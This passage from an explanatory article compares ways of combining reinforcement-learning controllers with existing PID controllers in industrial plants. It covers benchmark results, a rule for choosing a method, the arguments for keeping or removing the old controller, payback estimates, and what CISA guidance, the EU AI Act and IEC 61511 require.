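Here $J$ is the learner's score, $J_{\text{existing}}$ the old controller's score and $J_{\max}$ the theoretical maximum. The residual method's advantage is 0.02 on the four tanks and 0.77 on the furnace. Every learner beat the furnace's PID controller by about 25%, including the one that did not use it. The team's advice to keep the old controller in such cases therefore fits the four tanks but not the furnace.

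The score measures control quality, not money, so the 25% gain does not mean that a glass manufacturer would save 25% of its fuel. Berthelot and colleagues point out that they are not PID specialists and that an expert would probably have tuned a better controller for every task. They did not test MPC, which a real furnace might already have.

The furnace results also don't show the main benefit of having an old controller, which is its help during training. The final scores were almost the same whether or not the learner started with that help, but they were measured after a million simulated decisions and leave out what happened during most of them. On a real furnace, the owner would bear the consequences of those decisions.

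### When the critic never sees the learner's own actions

Berthelot and colleagues identify three ways in which help from an old controller can backfire. One affects methods such as IBRL, in which the critic chooses the action with the higher estimate. Suppose the hot-water tank has an adjustable burner. The old controller proposes turning it off, the learner proposes 5 kW, and the critic gives "off" the higher estimate. The plant then produces data about "off" and none about 5 kW. But the learner is trained on the critic's estimates of the learner's own proposals. If the critic's estimate for 5 kW is wrong, no new data will correct it as long as the critic keeps choosing the old controller's action.

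On the four tanks, IBRL scored 1.5% below plain RL, which the team attributes to the critic's blind spot. But jump-start and warm start scored even lower, and neither lets the critic choose. So the blind spot can't be the only reason the old controller's help lowered scores there.

Shorter tests on the aircraft give better evidence. With IBRL's selection rule, the learner scored 2,293 after 300,000 decisions. Replacing the fixed choice with a random one raised the score to 6,109. Comparing the two actions more cautiously, with the choice still fixed, raised it to 5,468. EDGE makes both changes and scored 6,230, so each change alone gave most of the improvement.

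EDGE uses several critics. It takes the lowest of their estimates for an action and subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$\check Q(s,a) = Q_{\min}(s,a) - \kappa\,\big(Q_{\max}(s,a) - Q_{\min}(s,a)\big)$$

The old controller then acts with probability

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\check Q(s,\,a_{\text{existing}}) - \check Q(s,\,a_{\text{learned}})\right)/\tau}}$$

Suppose two critics estimate the future cost of the old controller's action at €4.00 and €4.10, and the cost of the learner's action at €3.20 and €4.00. A rule that compares only the higher estimates would choose the learner, because €4.00 is less than €4.10. With $\kappa = 1$, EDGE adds the difference between the critics' estimates to the higher one, which gives €4.20 for the old controller and €4.80 for the learner. With $\tau = 0.5$, the old controller then acts 77% of the time and the learner 23%, so the critics keep receiving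 data about the learner's actions.

EDGE was not the best method on any of the four tasks, and the team presents it as a way to test these two design choices. The best value of $\kappa$ varied by a factor of more than 30 between tasks, and the best $\tau$ by a factor of 50, so an owner would have to tune both in a simulator. EDGE also makes a new random choice at every step. In the example, control would switch about once every three decisions, and such frequent switching risks instability and wear.

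### When corrections are too small or early data mislead

The residual method fails when the old controller needs a larger correction than the method allows. The aircraft's PID controller has fixed settings for steering towards a heading, but when the aircraft flies in a circle, the right heading changes constantly. The residual method scored 3,211 on this task, while all the other methods that used the old controller scored more than 9,000.

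The limit explains why the residual method stayed so far below the others, but not why it scored below the PID controller's 4,766. With a correction of zero, the residual method would have matched the PID controller, so either training made the combination worse or the difference is partly chance. The PID controller's results varied enough between runs for chance to be plausible.

When the old controller is good, the same limit is an advantage. On the four tanks, the residual method matched the PID controller from the first test onward, while the other methods needed hundreds of thousands of decisions to match it. At one decision every ten minutes, 200,000 decisions would take almost four years.

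Warm start had the best score on the aircraft, but it has a different weakness, which is that its early data come entirely from the old controller. Its score fell to −6,590 when it was trained with a badly tuned PID controller. EDGE, which can still use the old controller after the early stage, scored −4,745 in the same test. The difference is statistically clear but of little use to an owner, since both policies did far worse than the original PID controller.

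The team also tested errors that appear only after training, such as noisy measurements or a constant offset in the old controller's actions. On the aircraft, only the residual method kept a positive score with these errors, although it had the lowest score of the five without them. An owner whose sensors drift might therefore prefer a method that scores lower in an error-free simulation.

### A rule for choosing a method

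Berthelot and colleagues turn these results into a rule based on how good the old controller is, whether a failure ends the run, and what errors the owner expects. They measure the old controller's quality as a percentage of the score RL reaches.

| Situation | Recommended | Advised against |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller at 90% or more, failures don't end the run | Residual | IBRL |
| Old controller at 60% or less, failures don't end the run | IBRL, jump-start | Residual |
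| A failure ends the run | Jump-start, EDGE | Residual |
| Old controller badly tuned during training | Jump-start, EDGE | Warm start |
| Noisy measurements or biased actions after training | Residual | – |

The rule doesn't cover old controllers between 60 and 90%, a range that includes the glass furnace. There is also no good evidence for the rule in plants that have a strong controller but can still trip, which are common in industry. The rule excludes the residual method for these plants because a failure ends the run, but the aircraft was the only task in which that was true, and its controller was weak. The team derived the rule from the same four tasks and presents it as guidance for others to test.

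The percentage is hard to obtain in advance. The team defines it as a comparison of the old controller with unaided RL, which would give 101% for the four-tank controller and −78% for the aircraft's. The paper instead reports 98% and about 50%, which match a comparison with the best score any learner reached. An owner can't know that score before training all the learners. The team suggests a pilot run of unaided RL at about a tenth of the full length, or treating the old controller as weak if no estimate is available. Even the pilot would take almost two years on the hot-water tank, so it has to run in a simulator.

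### Leaving good loops alone

ENEOS Materials decided against replacing controllers that already worked. According to Control Global, ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura said the company looked for a process that still needed frequent action by operators, provided useful data, and mattered for stability, quality and energy use. He doesn't regard AI as a replacement for PID or advanced control.

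For the process industries as a whole, Bloor and colleagues similarly expect RL to succeed mainly by augmenting existing control. For well-understood processes, they would let RL choose setpoints and leave the proven loops below it unchanged. They consider learning a controller directly from data more suitable for processes that nobody can model well.

Their survey describes several ways to add learning without removing a controller. One learner trained on many simulated processes so that it could quickly tune a PI controller for a new process. Another has the structure of a PID controller built into its neural network. A third keeps an MPC controller's model up to date as a catalyst loses its activity. In each case, engineers still have a familiar type of controller to inspect.

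The best argument for leaving a good controller alone is that a small gain may not cover the learner's upkeep. The time an owner needs to recover the investment is

$$\text{payback time} = \frac{\text{project cost}}{\text{yearly saving} - \text{yearly upkeep}}$$

Suppose a plant spends €1 million a year on energy, the project costs €200,000, and the learner needs €50,000 of engineering time a year. A 2% saving is worth only €20,000 a year, so the project loses money every year. At 9%, the lower of the two savings in the Trane trials, the owner recovers the investment in five years, and at 13% in two and a half.

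But an owner must first find out which loops are good before leaving them alone. The simulated furnace's PID controller reached 75% of the maximum score, and an owner could not have told from its records that a learned policy could close three-quarters of the remaining gap. Steady operation and few complaints show that a controller is acceptable, but estimating how much better it could perform requires a simulator or a planned trial with different settings. If the estimated improvement is small, retuning the existing controller is probably a better investment than replacing it.

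### Keeping the old controller permanently

A second position is that the learned policy may run the plant, but the old controller should remain as a partner or fallback. ENEOS Materials, for example, kept conventional operation available, and Sakura summarised the principle as "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

The old controller is most useful in conditions the learned policy has not encountered. In the chemical plant simulated by Abbas's team, the PID controller contributed nothing under the disturbance used for training but helped again under a larger one. On EXL-50U, the learned policy performed worse when the plasma current fell outside its training conditions. A policy that has run well for a year can still encounter an extreme cold spell or an unusual raw material for the first time the following year.

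Keeping both controllers means maintaining both, because the owner relies on the old one when the learner fails. Suppose the owner of the hot-water tank replaces the gas burner with a heat pump that can't heat water above 60 °C. Retraining the learner takes care of normal operation, so everyone may forget to update the old rule. If the learner fails two years later, the old rule switches the heat pump on and keeps it on until the water reaches 75 °C. The heat pump can't reach that temperature, so it runs without a break until someone notices.

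Regular tests reduce this problem. If the tank costs €12 a day under the old rule and €11 under the learner, running the old rule for one day a month costs an extra €12 a year, about 3% of the savings. Each test day also lets the owner check whether the learner still saves money. The old controller still needs updating, but the tests reveal mistakes while engineers are watching.

Operators' skills are harder to maintain. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in the US and six other countries warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment safely by hand, and may miss a danger that the AI misses. The loss of skill affects plants whether or not they keep the old controller. It is most serious where the operators are the fallback, as at ENEOS Materials.

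### Removing it once the learner stands alone

Bolychev and colleagues argue for removing the old controller, which they treat as support the learner needs only during training. Their method leaves a single neural network, with no rule for choosing between controllers and no second program to update. Residual policies and safety filters, by contrast, leave the plant permanently dependent on an extra controller or checking program.

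They argue that training with the old controller helps the learner even after the controller is removed. The controller brings most training episodes to the goal, so the learner practises mainly on successful runs. This would explain why their standalone policies reached the goal more often than residual policies that still had the old controller.

The benchmark by Berthelot and colleagues gives some further support for removing the old controller. After training, the jump-start and warm-start policies choose every action themselves. They scored within 0.4% of the residual method, which still needs the PID controller, on the furnace and about 5% below it on the four tanks. However, both policies received the PID controller's internal values, such as its integral term, as inputs. A plant would have to keep calculating these values after removing the controller, or retrain the policy without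 them. Removing these inputs from EDGE on the aircraft task lowered its score by about 70%.

The reliability of the standalone policies is a bigger concern, because they sometimes missed the goal and the old controller never did. At one episode a day, the underwater vehicle's policy with TD3 would fail about three times a year, and the robot's about 21 times. The success rate of the robot's policies with SAC also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across ten runs, so an owner would have to test each policy before relying on it.

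Bolychev and colleagues also report that goal-reaching drops slightly near the end of training. They explain that the old controller had been rescuing episodes in which the learner made a mistake, and that by then it was used too little to keep doing so. This explanation is good, but it is also a reason to keep the old controller, because the rescues would be just as useful after training.

### What an owner loses by removing the fallback

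If the computer running the learned policy fails, production can continue as long as the old controller takes over within seconds. If the old controller has been removed, the plant has to hold its last settings, rely on an operator or shut down. Holding the last settings for an hour may be fine for an office chiller, but a cement kiln needs continual correction. A shutdown also leads to a restart, which is the most dangerous phase of operation in many plants.

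The safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe enough to run, also becomes harder to make. In a Simplex system, engineers can concentrate on verifying the old controller and the monitor. Once the old controller is gone, they have to show that the neural network itself behaves acceptably in every relevant condition, and show it again after retraining.

Owners can also remove one layer and keep the others. A learner that chooses setpoints can replace a long list of supervisory rules while the PID loops below it keep running. If the learner fails, a small program can return the setpoints to fixed, safe values, which on the hot-water tank are the thresholds of 65 and 75 °C. This program would save less money than the rules it replaces, but it is easier to maintain and test. This is the most convincing form of removal for plants with safe fixed setpoints. A kiln that needs different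 corrections every day has no such setpoints, so its owner has a stronger reason to keep the expert system.

Google, the Darmstadt team and ENEOS Materials all kept the ability to switch back to conventional or manual operation. The evidence for removing the old controller completely therefore comes from simulations, mostly of tasks in which a failed attempt does no harm.

### What standards, law and official guidance require

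CISA's guidance for operators of critical infrastructure is not legally binding. It recommends that they examine the business case before using AI, test models continuously, monitor them in operation, build in failsafe mechanisms and include AI in their incident response plans. It warns that models can become less accurate when a production process changes, and that false alarms can distract operators or cause unnecessary stoppages. It also notes that regulators may require a record of how an AI system reached its decisions, which can be difficult to produce. A program that logs each proposal, each intervention and the action the plant received would provide at least part of that record.

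The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects people or equipment. A learned policy that only adjusts setpoints to cut costs in a heating network would therefore probably not be high-risk under this category, while a learned monitor that decides when the old controller must take over probably would be. The sectors listed in this category do not include cement works or chemical plants.

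Where the Act's high-risk rules apply, they require risk management, automatic logs and human oversight, including a way to stop the system safely. The system must also be robust. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this, and the Act does not require the backup to be the old controller. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider defined and documented in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification. This favours approving fixed limits in advance over reviewing every retrained version.

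IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industry, mainly concerns trips and interlocks. These must be sufficiently independent of the ordinary control system, whether that system runs on rules or a neural network. Unless engineers built an ordinary controller to the standard's requirements, they may not assume that it has a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), or claim that it reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten.

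This restriction lets the owner estimate how much removing the old controller would reduce safety. Suppose the learner drives the hot-water tank towards 85 °C once a year. The old controller fails to stop it one time in ten, and the interlock fails one time in 100, so the tank overheats about once in 1,000 years. The owner may count the old controller as a separate safeguard only if it is sufficiently independent of the learner, which rules out two programs that share a computer and a thermometer. If the old controller qualifies and the owner removes it, the tank overheats about once in 100 years. Restoring the original level of safety then requires an interlock that fails only one time in 1,000.
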